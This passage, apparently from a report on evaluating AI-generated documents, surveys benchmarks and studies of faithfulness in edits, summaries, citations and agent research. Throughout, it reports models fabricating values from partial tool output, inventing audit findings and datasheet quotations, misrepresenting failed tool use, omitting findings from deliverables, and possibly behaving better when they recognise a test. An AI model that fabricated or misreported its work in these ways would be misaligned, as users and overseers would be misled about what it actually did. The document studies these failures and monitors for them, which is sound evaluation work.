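where P is the points earned for meeting requirements, D the deductions for damage and M the maximum. A file that earns 15 points out of 20 and loses 4 for damage scores 11/20, or 0.55. This separates a nearly finished job from a hopeless one. Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *PPT-Eval*, also give partial credit for this reason. In their PowerPoint tasks, Claude 4.5 Opus fully succeeded in 45% of cases but had an average partial score of 57%.

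Deductions only cover damage that someone thought of in advance. Zhou and colleagues note that testers can list the requirements in a request but not everything that might go wrong. Comparing all content outside the request's scope with the original avoids this problem, because any difference counts as damage until someone decides it is harmless.

Whether an unrequested change matters depends on what happens to the file next. Replacing a formula with its current value does no harm in a report that someone will print and file. In a workbook that the finance team updates every month, the same replacement will give a wrong total as soon as the data change. A strict verdict with a list of the differences is more useful than a score, because the user can use the list to decide which changes matter.

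### What each method can detect

The table compares a check against both lists with a round trip, assuming that the model makes no other errors:

| Error | Check against both lists | Round trip |
|---|---|---|
| The model returns the file unchanged | Detected | Missed |
| The model corrects the workbook but not the chart | Detected if the chart is on the list | Missed, because undoing the correction restores the original |
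| The model alters a raw record | Detected if the record is on the list | Detected, unless the second edit happens to reverse it |
| The model makes a hidden sheet visible | Detected if the list covers visibility | Detected only if the scoring covers visibility |
| Small errors build up over 20 edits | Detected only with new lists for each edit | Detected |

Under-editing is the biggest difference. Some models achieve high reconstruction scores, but those scores are weak evidence of whether the models would carry a correction through a set of linked files.

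Round-trip tests take much less work to extend because nobody has to prepare an answer key. Kim and colleagues marked the objects for all 183 of their tasks by hand, and they say this limits how fast their test can grow. Wu and Wu saved effort by building their 50 hard tasks on only four sets of source material, so the results are less varied than one would expect from 50 tasks.

A list can also contain mistakes. If its author overlooks a paragraph that quotes the old electricity total, a model that leaves the old total there will pass, and a model that corrects it may fail for changing protected text.

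## Checking a summary or report against its sources, claim by claim

A tester can't check a summary by measuring how similar it is to its source, because a summary shouldn't match its source the way an edited file should match the original. Measuring its similarity to an expert's reference summary wouldn't work either, because a good summary with different wording would lose points, while a copy of the reference with one wrong figure would get almost full marks.

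### Splitting a summary into claims

Testers can avoid this problem by checking one claim at a time:

1. Split the deliverable into single claims, each of which someone can check by itself.
2. Find the passage in the source that bears on each claim.
3. Label the claim "supported" if it follows from the passage, "contradicted" if the two can't both be true, or "absent" if nothing in the source bears on it.
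4. Calculate the share of claims that are supported:

support = supported claims / all claims in the deliverable.

Suppose a youth club receives this invented letter:

> The foundation will give the club $40,000 for its summer programme. It will pay $20,000 on May 1 and $20,000 on September 1. It will make the second payment only if the club submits a spending report by July 15. The club may use the money for travel and equipment, but not for salaries.

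The treasurer asks a model for a summary and gets this:

> The foundation will give the club $40,000 for its summer programme, with $20,000 on May 1 and $20,000 on September 1. The club may use the money for travel and equipment.

The summary makes five claims: the total, the two payments and the two permitted uses. The letter supports each one, so support is 5/5, or 100%. If the summary had put the second payment at $25,000, this method would have marked that claim as contradicted. It would have marked a remark that the foundation may renew the grant as absent from the source. But it misses a more expensive error, which is that the summary leaves out the spending report. A treasurer who reads only the summary won't know about the report and could lose $20,000.

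A careful checker might reject the claim about September 1, but only after reading the letter's third sentence, which makes that payment conditional. The second sentence alone supports the claim, and a program that looks up the closest passage for each claim could easily stop there.

The percentage of supported claims also depends on how finely the tester splits the text. A summary with one false claim out of four scores 75%. If another tester splits the three true claims into nine smaller ones, the same summary scores 90%. Scores from tests that split text differently aren't comparable.

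### Counting the facts that should be there

Finding omissions takes a second measure. Before reading the summary, someone lists the facts it has to contain, and the tester then calculates

coverage = required facts that appear / all required facts.

The treasurer's list might consist of the total, the two payment dates, the spending report and the ban on salaries. The summary includes three of these five items, so coverage is 60%. Both omissions count equally unless the tester gives them different weights. Someone who only books the club's travel would write a different list, and the same summary would get a different score.

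Each measure is easy to satisfy without the other. The sentence "The foundation will give the club $40,000" has 100% support and 20% coverage. A copy of the whole letter would score 100% on both without summarising anything, so a tester also has to limit the summary's length.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Google, combines two similar measures for questions about images. People listed the essential facts for each question, and an LLM judge then decided whether an answer covered those facts and whether it contradicted the list, the image or common knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts in 67.7% of its answers and avoided contradictions in 58.8%. GPT-5 covered the facts less often (59.9%) but avoided contradictions more often (64.7%). Both models did both in less than half of their answers.

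Those answers described pictures, but document summaries probably involve the same trade-off, since every extra fact is another chance to get something wrong. A test that checks only whether the sources support each claim will give higher scores to models that write less.

### How often models keep to the documents they receive

The same suite includes FACTS Grounding, which tests whether long answers stay within a supplied document. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) introduced the test with 1,719 examples. Each has a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a task such as summarizing or rewriting, and an instruction to use only the document.

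Two LLM judges read each whole response, and one unsupported claim is enough to fail it. The test doesn't calculate the share of supported claims. The judges also reject responses that are too vague to answer the request. For example, a summary of why revenue fell might read "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The financial report supports this sentence, but the sentence gives no reasons for the fall. This rule removes empty answers, but it doesn't check whether a fuller answer left out an important fact.

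These are some of the results Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025 for the second version of the test. The margins of error are between 2 and 3.5 points.

| Model | Responses that passed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT 5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% |
| GPT 5.1 | 50.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% |

A pass rate of 74% doesn't mean that a quarter of the claims were unsupported. If a response makes 20 claims and each has a 98.5% chance of being supported, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are supported is

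0.985²⁰ ≈ 0.74.

The best models may have got nearly every claim right, but about one in four summaries still contains something the judges couldn't find in the document.

Newer models didn't always do better. Gemini 3 Pro scored 5 points lower than its predecessor, and GPT 5.1 almost 20 points lower than GPT 5. By March 2026 the highest score had risen only slightly, to 76.17% for GPT-5.2, according to Doroshenko's newsletter. All of these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026.

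FACTS Grounding also leaves out some common office work. The people who wrote its requests avoided anything that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or logical reasoning. The test therefore doesn't measure whether a model would add up the entries correctly if a treasurer asked for a paragraph on the year's spending.

Vectara, a software company, runs a better-known ranking that covers only summaries. Models summarise a fixed set of articles, and an automatic detector flags content the articles don't support. The company has since introduced a harder version with articles it doesn't publish, so developers can't train their models on them. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, even for the same model.

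### How well automatic graders agree with people

Both rankings depend on a program's ability to recognise an unsupported claim. Cheng and colleagues tested possible judges for FACTS Grounding on 320 responses that people had already rated. The precision and recall they report imply that people accepted 252 of the responses and rejected 68. From the same figures one can work out how each judge did:

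| Judge | Version of the test | Bad responses caught (of 68) | Good responses rejected (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | First | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | First | 20 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | First | 19 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Second | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | Second | 46 | 69 |

The judges in the first version missed most of the bad responses. This helps explain why the top score fell from 83.6% in December 2024 to 74.2% a year later on the same requests. The test became stricter, so the fall isn't evidence that models got worse.

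The newer judges catch more bad responses, but they also reject many good ones. People agreed with only 40% of GPT-5's rejections and 44% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. A judge that accepted every response would have caught nothing, yet it would have matched people's verdicts 79% of the time, more often than either model. Overall agreement is therefore a poor way to choose a judge when most of the material is good.

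These errors matter less for ranking models than for checking a single summary. Of the 320 responses, the two newer judges accepted 70% on average and people accepted 79%, so the published scores may be several points too low. The ranking could still be about right if the judges' errors are similar across models. But one judge's verdict on one summary could easily be wrong, whether it accepts or rejects the summary.

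### Whether cited pages support the sentences that cite them

A report from web research doesn't come with a folder of source documents, but a checker can open the pages it cites. *EVERYDAY BENCH* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 77 everyday jobs, such as comparing products, planning a trip or researching a market, and let them choose their own sources. An LLM judge, GPT-5.4, then opened the cited pages and decided whether each one matched the claim fully, partly or not at all. If a page wouldn't open, the claim counted as unverified, not false.

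Two people independently rated 90 pairs of claims and pages, with equal numbers of each verdict. Huang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa averaged 0.709 between the judge and the people, and was 0.810 between the two people.

The two newer FACTS judges reach only about 0.3 by the same kind of measure. One likely reason is that comparing one claim with one page is easier than searching a long document for evidence that supports a whole response. The comparison is only approximate, because the EverydayBench figure includes partial credit for near misses, and kappa tends to be higher when the verdicts are evenly balanced. Still, it suggests that checking claims separately works better than asking for one verdict on the whole text.

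To find out where agents lost points, Huang and colleagues compared four leading configurations with six cheap ones. The leading group consisted of two Claude models (Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1) and two OpenAI models (GPT-6.1 Sol, and GPT-6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting). The judge scored each part of a deliverable, such as a table or a plan, from 1 to 5, and anything below 5 counted as a deduction. These are the deductions for faulty citations, per 100 parts:

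| Fault | Leading group | Cheap group |
|---|---|---|
| The claim goes further than the cited page | 9.1 | 5.4 |
| The value isn't on the cited page | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| The value differs from the cited page | 3.9 | 5.2 |

The leading models did worse on the first kind of fault. When a bookstore wanted sourced ideas for growing its newsletter, Claude Opus 5.5 proposed rewarding customers who refer others, with prizes ranging from a public mention to store credit. The page it cited supported only the public mention, but a reader who opened it would find a referral scheme and might well stop checking.

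The cheap models' errors were more often serious. GPT-5.6 Luna, running in a harness called Pi, was asked for the next dates of several conferences. It reported that the 2027 meeting of CVPR, a computer vision conference, would be in Nashville and that the dates weren't out yet. The page it cited gave Seattle and the dates. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model using a value it already had from an earlier meeting without checking it against the page.

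The table counts faulty parts of deliverables, not faulty citations, so it doesn't give the chance that any one citation is bad. It does show that a link next to a sentence is weak evidence for the details in that sentence, even when the best models of late 2026 wrote it.

Web pages also change. When Huang and colleagues graded the same finished work again 30 days later, the average score fell from 69.0% to 61.4% because prices and other details on the cited pages had changed. Someone who checks an old report against the current pages can't easily tell an error from an update, but could with a saved copy of each page.

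### Grading finished work by preference or by rubric

People who commission a report need its claims to be supported, but they also need it to be complete, clear and in a format they can use. Benchmarks of professional work therefore often grade the deliverable as a whole.

One approach is to ask experts which of two deliverables they prefer. *EVOCOWORK* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives GDPval, a benchmark of work from different occupations, as an example. An expert can notice weaknesses that nobody thought to put on a list. But a preference is relative, so the preferred deliverable may contain errors too, and a win rate doesn't show how many. Finding a wrong figure also means going back to the sources, which takes much longer than reading two reports, and an expert who doesn't do this is likely to prefer the better-written report. The edit that reversed a student's reason for opposing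 self-driving cars read smoothly enough to do well in such a comparison.

The other approach is a rubric, a list of requirements with points for each. EvoCowork, from October 2026, has 240 office tasks with a separate scoring scheme for each. Programs check the submitted files for things like correct facts, working formulas and agreement between files. For presentations and PDFs where layout matters, a model that can read images also scores the appearance. The total is

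r = 0.7d + 0.3v,

where d is the score from the programs and v the visual score, both normally between 0 and 1.

This total can be higher for a less accurate file. A good-looking presentation with d = 0.8 and v = 1 gets 0.86, while a plainer one with d = 0.9 and v = 0.7 gets 0.84. Liu and colleagues record the two scores separately, and d is the more useful one for anyone who cares mainly about faithfulness.

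The best system tested, Claude Code with the model GLM 5.3, scored 42.25 out of 100 overall. It scored 30.62 on tasks requiring several kinds of office file that had to agree with each other. The same model scored 6.88 on those tasks in another harness, OpenCode. These are average scores, not percentages of tasks completed.

Liu and colleagues used a method called ACE to revise an agent's written guidance after feedback on single presentations, documents and spreadsheets. The agent's score rose by 4.90 points on new tasks of those kinds, but by only 0.03 points on tasks with several kinds of file. They ran the method once, so the exact numbers could be partly luck.

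### Facts outside the rubric

A rubric only covers what its writers put in it. If a report contains 60 facts and the rubric checks 15 of them, a model that alters one fact at random escapes detection with probability

45/60 = 0.75,

or three times in four. If it alters three, all of them escape about 41% of the time. Rubric writers choose the facts they consider important, so the errors that escape should matter less on average. But the same fact can be minor to the writer of a rubric and essential to someone who uses the report.

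Even an error that the rubric catches may have little effect on the result. Getting two of 15 equally weighted facts wrong would still leave a score of 87%, above the 85% pass mark in EverydayBench.

A rubric can cover every claim of one kind with a single rule instead of listing facts one by one. In one EverydayBench task, the agent has to find studio apartments to rent. The criteria require it to calculate every monthly cost correctly and to quote only rents that appear on the property's own page. These rules apply however many apartments the agent recommends. This approach works when the tester can predict what kinds of claim the report will make.

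Checking the sources also changes the grade. Huang and colleagues scored 50 finished pieces of work in two ways. A judge with only the rubric gave them an average of 66.7%. Under the full procedure, the judge also received the results of the automatic checks and the comparison with cited pages, and the average was 50.1%. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the citations from that of the other checks, but it suggests that a judge with only a rubric gives credit for a lot of work that closer checking would reject. The full procedure also caught 90.7% of the faults the researchers inserted to test it.

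Even with the same rubric and the same evidence, two people often gave different scores. On 72 parts of deliverables, their kappa with each other was 0.642, and the judge's average kappa with them was 0.628, so the judge was about as reliable as a person here.

A deliverable passes EverydayBench if it scores at least 85% overall and at least 3 out of 5 on every part. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, each passing 42 of the 77 tasks (54.55%). Across all 23 configurations, 32.30% of attempts passed. An unsupported claim lowers the score but doesn't automatically fail the task, and when a leading model claimed more than its source supported, it usually lost a single point. Some passing reports may therefore contain details that their sources don't support.

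### Findings that never reach the delivered file

An agent can also find an important fact during its research and leave it out. Huang and colleagues checked for this by searching both the delivered files and the trace, the record of the agent's messages and tool use. If a point the user needed was in neither, the agent hadn't looked into it. If the point was in the trace but not in the files, or appeared only where the user was unlikely to notice it, the agent had failed to report it.

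In one task, the user wanted to know what three jobs in AI pay and how fast they are growing, using data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. For machine learning engineers, the user asked for the software developer figures instead. But the bureau's category also includes people who test software and check its quality, so the figures cover a broader group than the user would think. GPT-6.1 Sol found this out during its research but didn't mention it in the table or the summary it delivered.

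This is the same kind of omission as the missing condition in the grant letter. Every figure in the table can match the bureau's and be cited correctly, but the user will still misread them. Checking the claims can't reveal the problem, because the missing point isn't among them. A list of required facts would catch it if its author already knew how the bureau groups its jobs.

The leading group had 9.0 deductions per 100 parts for failing to report a finding, and the cheap group had 9.6. For needs that the agents never looked into, the leading group had 7.5 and the cheap group had 12.6. The better models investigated more of what users needed, but were hardly better at reporting what they found. Claude Sonnet 5.5 sorted the deductions into these types. It agreed with human labels on 92 of 100 examples, but the researchers had used the same 100 to define the types, so it may be less accurate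 on the rest.

Some of these omissions are therefore visible only in the trace, and people who delegate a report usually read only the report. In the wage task, one sentence under the table would have been enough to disclose the omission.

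## Tests that plant a known fault or vary the input

Researchers found the missing note under the wage table only by searching the agent's trace for it. Testers can avoid such a search by planting the fault themselves. For example, a tester could delete the March entries from a copy of the ledger and ask a model for the year's spending. If the model gives a full-year figure without mentioning that March is missing, the answer is unfaithful whatever the figure, so the tester doesn't have to work out the right total.

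A planted fault is an error, gap or conflict that testers put into the input so they know the right response in advance. Testers can also change something that shouldn't matter, such as the file format, and see whether the result changes.

| What the tester does | What a faithful deliverable contains |
|---|---|
| Removes a file or part of one | A statement that the material is missing |
| Makes a tool fail | The right answer by another route, or a report of the failure |
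| Makes two passages contradict each other | A note about the conflict |
| Changes only the file format | The same content as before |

### Questions about deleted images

In one of the simplest tests of this kind, OpenAI deleted all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, so the only honest response was that there was nothing to read. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that its o3 model still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, while GPT-5 did so 9% of the time.

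In a related test, every call to a web-browsing tool returned an error. OpenAI reported in GPT-5's system card, which describes the model's safety tests, that 61% of o3's responses and 11% of GPT-5's were deceptive, meaning that they misrepresented what the model had done or thought. Some of the improvement may be specific to these situations, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks with disabled tools and deleted content and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

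Later models did worse with missing images. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) reported how often models answered questions despite the missing image, with separate rates for prompts with strict output rules, such as "Only output an integer", and prompts with looser ones. GPT-5.1 answered about 34% of the questions in both cases. GPT-5.2 answered 54% under the looser rules and 88.8% under the strict ones.

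According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 prioritized the output rule over declining to answer. That explanation fits the gap between the two rates, but it can't account for the 54% rate when the model had more room to mention the missing image. Both models were deceptive about 9% of the time with the broken browsing tool, so a good result on one kind of missing input is weak evidence of how a model will handle another.

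The effect of strict rules matters for office work because people often ask for a single figure or a completed form. If the treasurer's template has a box for the total but no space for comments, the model has to break the template to report a missing file.

Anthropic uses two sets of 500 prompts, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026. One set contains requests for work that requires a tool the model doesn't have, and the other includes prompts that refer to missing attachments. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 responded properly to 89.5% of the prompts about tools and 91.8% of those with missing material.

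### Tools that return only part of the data

A tool that returns half of a table can be more dangerous than one that returns nothing, because the model can build an answer from the half it has. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested this with four models: two sizes of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The 30 tasks involved reading files, querying databases and fetching data from a local server. In each run, the researchers made one chosen tool call fail in one of nine ways. Every task had another way to get the answer.

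Because the researchers knew the right answers, they could classify each outcome as correct, fabricated (a wrong or unsupported value stated as fact), or an honest failure, which usually meant that the agent reported that the data weren't available. In one fabricated answer, a tool had returned half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported $32,000 as the revenue "across all rows", when the real total was $48,750.

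To find out what causes fabrication, the researchers made the same tool call fail at the same point and varied only what it returned:

| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data were unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Kaynar and colleagues emphasise that a plain denial leads to honest failure, as it did in their main experiment when the agent lacked permission to open a file. In this comparison, though, honest failures were about equally common in all three cases. The main difference is that agents that received a denial more often found the right answer by another route, while agents that received half a table had no obvious reason to look for one.

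The size of the effect varied between models. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated 25% of its answers with partial data and none after a denial, while the smallest Llama model fabricated 37% with partial data and 33% after a denial.

Agents made little effort to recheck partial or garbled data. In the main experiment, the tool returned such data in 609 runs, and agents repeated the call at most once in 554 of them. Reasoning in writing before each action reduced fabrication somewhat. When the researchers removed this step, the fabrication rate rose from 17.3% to 25.6% across all nine faults, and from 38% to 52% for truncated data.

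The 38% fabrication rate is probably too low because it includes runs that the fault didn't affect. In 17 of the 324 runs, the agent never made the call that was meant to fail, and in another 84 the fault changed nothing, for instance because the result had only one row. If nearly all the fabricated answers came from the other 223 runs, the rate in those runs was over 50%.

### A second model that watches the first

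Kaynar and colleagues also tested a monitor, a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) that followed each agent's work. Once an error had appeared, the monitor reviewed every step and could send the agent a correction. It also checked the final answer before the agent delivered it:

- A program looked for the answer's main values in what the tools had returned, and objected if it found none of them.
- If the answer contained no value to check, the monitor asked the agent to restate its result.
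- For sums, averages and counts, a program repeated the calculation from the rows the agent had received.
- In the remaining cases, a language model checked whether the agent had answered the question asked.

The agent could revise its answer once after an objection. The researchers relied mainly on programs because an earlier version, which simply asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated, had worked badly. Of its 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 to correct ones.

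The monitor reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. With truncated data, it reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. A truncated table produces no error message, so the monitor never intervened in 224 of the 324 runs with truncated data. The final checks didn't help much either, because an agent that receives only half the rows can still add them correctly.

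Telling the agents to report unavailable data and never invent values had a similar weakness, because agents can't report gaps they haven't noticed. The instruction lowered fabrication to 13.7% overall but left it at about 40% for truncated data.

### An auditor that invented errors

People also use models to look for errors in documents, and planted errors are an obvious way to test how well they do it. Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, put three errors into each of 150 published research papers. One was a misspelling and one reversed a claim, for example by changing "robust" to "fragile". The third was absurd, such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain". They then asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of the papers:

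| How the model received the papers | Papers | Planted errors found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 2 | 3 of 6 (50%) | 19% to 81% |
| Small batches (3 and 7 papers) | 10 | 18 of 30 (60%) | 42% to 75% |
| Six large batches (8 papers each) | 48 | 4 of 144 (2.8%) | 1% to 7% |

The first two rates are based on too few errors for the difference between them to be meaningful. In the single-paper tests, the model found all three errors in one paper and none in the other. But the drop to 2.8% is far too large to be due to chance.

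In the large batches, the model didn't report any difficulty. It returned a table of findings in the requested format, with page numbers and reasons, but it had invented many of them, including a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster". Searching the papers for each quoted phrase would have exposed the invented findings.

Parekh and colleagues describe this as performance collapsing as batches grow, but their design gives reason to doubt that. The model found 15 of 21 errors in a batch of seven papers, and the large batches had only one more paper. The model also had to fetch every paper from a web address. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that it may have failed to retrieve the papers, and that they can't separate this from overload. If retrieval failed, the model was answering questions about documents it didn't have, as it did with the deleted images. The four correct findings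 suggest that it had read at least parts of some papers.

The request may also have encouraged the model to invent errors, since asking it to identify errors implied that there were some. Running the same request on untouched papers would show how often the model invents errors when there are none. In the one paper where it found no planted errors, it reported six others, and nobody has checked whether those were real.

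### A right value from an unopened datasheet

A model can also give the right answer without reading the document. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, found this at the chip maker Infineon while testing models for a service that extracts values from manufacturers' component datasheets. The model Qwen gave correct values but invented the accompanying quotations from the datasheet. The log of its tool calls showed that it had never opened the file.

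The cause was another strict output rule. The software required each reply to fit a fixed structure, which prevented the model from calling any tools on the server that ran Qwen. The model may have learned the values in training. The prompt may also have included them, since a later code review found two ways that prompts leaked the graded answers. The researchers fixed both leaks before the main tests.

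Checking the value against the datasheet can't reveal this fault, because the value is right. The fault still matters, because a model that doesn't open the file will go wrong when a datasheet contains a value it can't recall or guess. The invented quotation is also an unfaithful addition, even though the number beside it is correct.

Ye and Lin therefore wrote two rules that look only at which tools the model used:

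- Flag the run if the model never opened any part of the datasheet.
- Flag the run if the model read the datasheet but never used the text search or the table extractor, which it could have used to double-check.

To test the rules, the researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice on each of 25 specifications, once without the tools for reading the datasheet and once without the tools for double-checking. They then set the final value to a correct one, so that a check of the value would find nothing wrong. The rules flagged all 50 runs with planted faults and none of the 207 ordinary runs with correct values.

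The perfect detection rate follows from how the researchers made the faults. A rule that flags runs without a search will flag every run in which the search tool was unavailable. Ye and Lin acknowledge that the result is true "by construction". It shows that the rules work as written, but not what share of real failures they would catch.

The absence of false alarms in 207 runs is more informative, but the runs repeat the same 25 specifications. If each specification counts as one case, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 11%.

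Ye and Lin also tested faults that their rules weren't designed for. In 100 runs with Claude and GPT-5.1, the tools worked but returned either nothing or text from the wrong datasheet. The models gave an answer in only 8 runs, but all 8 answers were wrong. In one, Claude answered a question about a light sensor's operating temperature by copying a line about a motor driver. Neither rule can catch such a run, because the model did use its tools. Searching the right datasheet for the quoted text would have caught the six answers taken from the wrong one.

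The rules have had little testing in everyday use. By the time of the study in August 2026, the service had done 126 jobs, but only 14 of them could have triggered a flag, and none did. A person had found the original failure by reading a log.

### The same content in four file formats

A test can also vary the input without planting a fault. If a tester saves the same patient record as plain text and as a table, a model should reach the same conclusion from both. The tester can compare the two conclusions without knowing the right one. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing and use it when a program's correct output is hard to determine.

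In *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used this method on four document workflows, each consisting of a model and the software that reads the uploaded file. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Long, all well behind the leading models when the study appeared in July 2026. The researchers saved each of 1,000 cases, including medical exam questions, patient records and credit card accounts, as plain text, Markdown (text with simple formatting marks), JSON (which labels each piece of data) and CSV (which arranges the data in a table). Each workflow processed every file three times, for a total of 48,000 runs.

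In one example, GPT-4o had to decide which of two patients should receive care first. Given their information as plain text, it noted a leg fracture, found no sign that either case was more urgent, and gave the patients equal priority. When the same information was in a CSV file, it put Patient A first and cited the patients' jobs.

The study tests three rules. Let D(x, f) be the decision that a workflow reaches on content x in format f. For any two formats f₁ and f₂, the decision should be the same:

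D(x, f₁) = D(x, f₂).

The cited evidence should also be similar. The researchers sorted it into categories such as age, symptom or job. If A and B are the sets of categories cited for two formats, their similarity is

J = (number of categories in both A and B) / (number of categories in either),

and J must be at least 0.3. Suppose a model cites age, symptom and income from the text file, but age and job from the CSV file. One category out of four appears in both, so J is 0.25 and the evidence has changed too much. The last rule concerns repeated runs. If a workflow reaches the same decision three times in one format, it should also do so in the others.

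| What should stay the same | Cases that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| The decision | 41.33% |
| The evidence cited | 25.14% |
| Whether repeated runs agree | 45.33% |

Comparing only the decisions would have missed about a third of the cases where the evidence changed, because the decision stayed the same. The evidence rule can also miss errors, because it compares categories and not values. If a workflow reads a patient's age as 65 in one format and 56 in another, both count as "age" and the rule finds no change.

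The 41% also overstates the effect of format, because part of it is ordinary variation between runs. It counts any disagreement among single runs in the four formats, but some of these workflows gave different decisions even when they read the same file again. With certain CSV files, as few as 11% of cases got the same decision all three times.

However, format did affect accuracy, with errors concentrated in CSV. On the patient records, accuracy averaged 93.05% with plain text and 67.92% with CSV. The size of the drop depended on the workflow. Qwen-Long's accuracy fell by 56 points, while Gemini's fell by less than 4.

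Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies that users could apply without changing the model. Combining several answers by vote helped only a little. Controlling which format reached the workflow reduced the number of inconsistent decisions by 44.21% in the best case.

Consistency is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because a workflow that misread a record the same way in all four formats would satisfy every rule.

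### Planted faults and natural ones

A planted fault may be easier to find than errors people make by accident. In the audit study, Gemini found 9 of 12 absurd phrases in the single papers and small batches, but only 6 of 12 reversed claims and 6 of 12 misspellings. With samples this small, the difference could be chance. The phrase "dolphin choir" also accounted for more than half of the absurd errors, so finding it once made it easier to find again.

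Models do worse on natural errors. Parekh and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark of 83 published papers whose errors led to corrections or retractions, and no model found more than 21.1% of those errors. Gemini had found 58% of the planted errors before the large batches. The models and papers differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that a score on planted errors shouldn't be read as the share of real errors a model would catch.

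Tests with planted faults also can't show how often a problem arises in practice. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 was far more likely than GPT-5.1 to answer questions about missing images, but less likely to give deceptive responses in real conversations (1.6% compared with 7.7%). Both results can be right, because the missing-image test covers one unusual situation and the figures for real conversations combine many kinds of deception.

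Measuring real conversations is difficult because nobody knows the right response in advance. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.2, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. The labels can be wrong. A similar monitor that OpenAI checked in 2025 caught 84% of deceptive responses, and 81% of its flags were correct. A test with a deleted file leaves much less room for such mistakes, so the two methods work best together.

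### Models that recognise a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may take more care than it would in real work, which would make it look more reliable than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists this awareness as a limitation of the company's alignment tests and adds that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, Anthropic found that the model mentioned being tested more often than other recent models did. Another measure suggested the opposite, but Anthropic considered that measure mistaken.

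Those findings come from tests of a model's general conduct, and nobody seems to have measured how much recognizing a test affects the results when the fault is planted in a document. A model is probably more likely to suspect a test when the fault is bizarre, such as a dolphin choir in a paper on logistics, than when it is a common mistake, such as a forgotten attachment or an incomplete table export. The truncated tables in the study by Kaynar and colleagues are among the most natural of these faults, and they led to more fabricated answers than any other fault in that study.

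## Why the person who receives the result seldom catches the error

Testers who delete half of a table know what is missing and where to look, but a treasurer who gets a ledger back from a model doesn't know whether it contains an error. The treasurer has the new files and a message that describes the job as done. The treasurer could still compare the files with the original ledger, but delegated the job to avoid going through that ledger.

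It is also hard to know when to stop checking. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, says in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) that people usually know when something they are making is finished, but someone checking a model's work doesn't know how many errors it has, if any, or what they look like.

### What a check costs

Delegation saves effort only if checking the result costs less than doing the work. Suppose a job takes W hours by hand, checking the model's version takes R hours, and the model's version is good enough with probability p. Someone who tries the model first, and does the job by hand if the result is bad, spends on average

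R + (1 − p)W

hours. That is less than W only if R is less than pW.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, provides rough values for all three. The tasks took experts 7 hours on average, and comparing deliverables for the same task took them a little over an hour. They rated the deliverables of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as a human expert's in 47.6% of cases. With W = 7, R = 1 and p = 0.476, trying the model first takes about 4.7 hours instead of 7.

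This calculation assumes that the check catches every bad result. An hour may be enough to decide which of two reports is better, but some of these tasks came with up to 17 reference files, and checking each figure against them could take much longer. If a proper check took 4 hours, trying the model first would take 7.7 hours on average, and there would be no saving. A person who checks for only an hour will save time, but partly by accepting errors that a longer check would have found.

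How much work a proper check takes depends on the task. Once someone sets it up, a program can compare the entries in a split ledger with the original in seconds. For a summary of research papers, *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that checking takes nearly as much thought as doing the work, because the checker has to read the same papers. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that each reader who wants to be sure has to trace the claims to their evidence again. If the treasurer skips the check, the auditor has to do it or trust that the treasurer did.

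People may cut back on checking suddenly rather than gradually. In the mathematical model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker weighs the effort of checking against the harm from errors, and a small change in the worker's or the AI's ability can switch the best choice from checking the AI's work to accepting it unchecked. The model describes a worker who calculates the best choice, not how real workers behave, but it suggests how a slightly better AI system could lead to much less checking.

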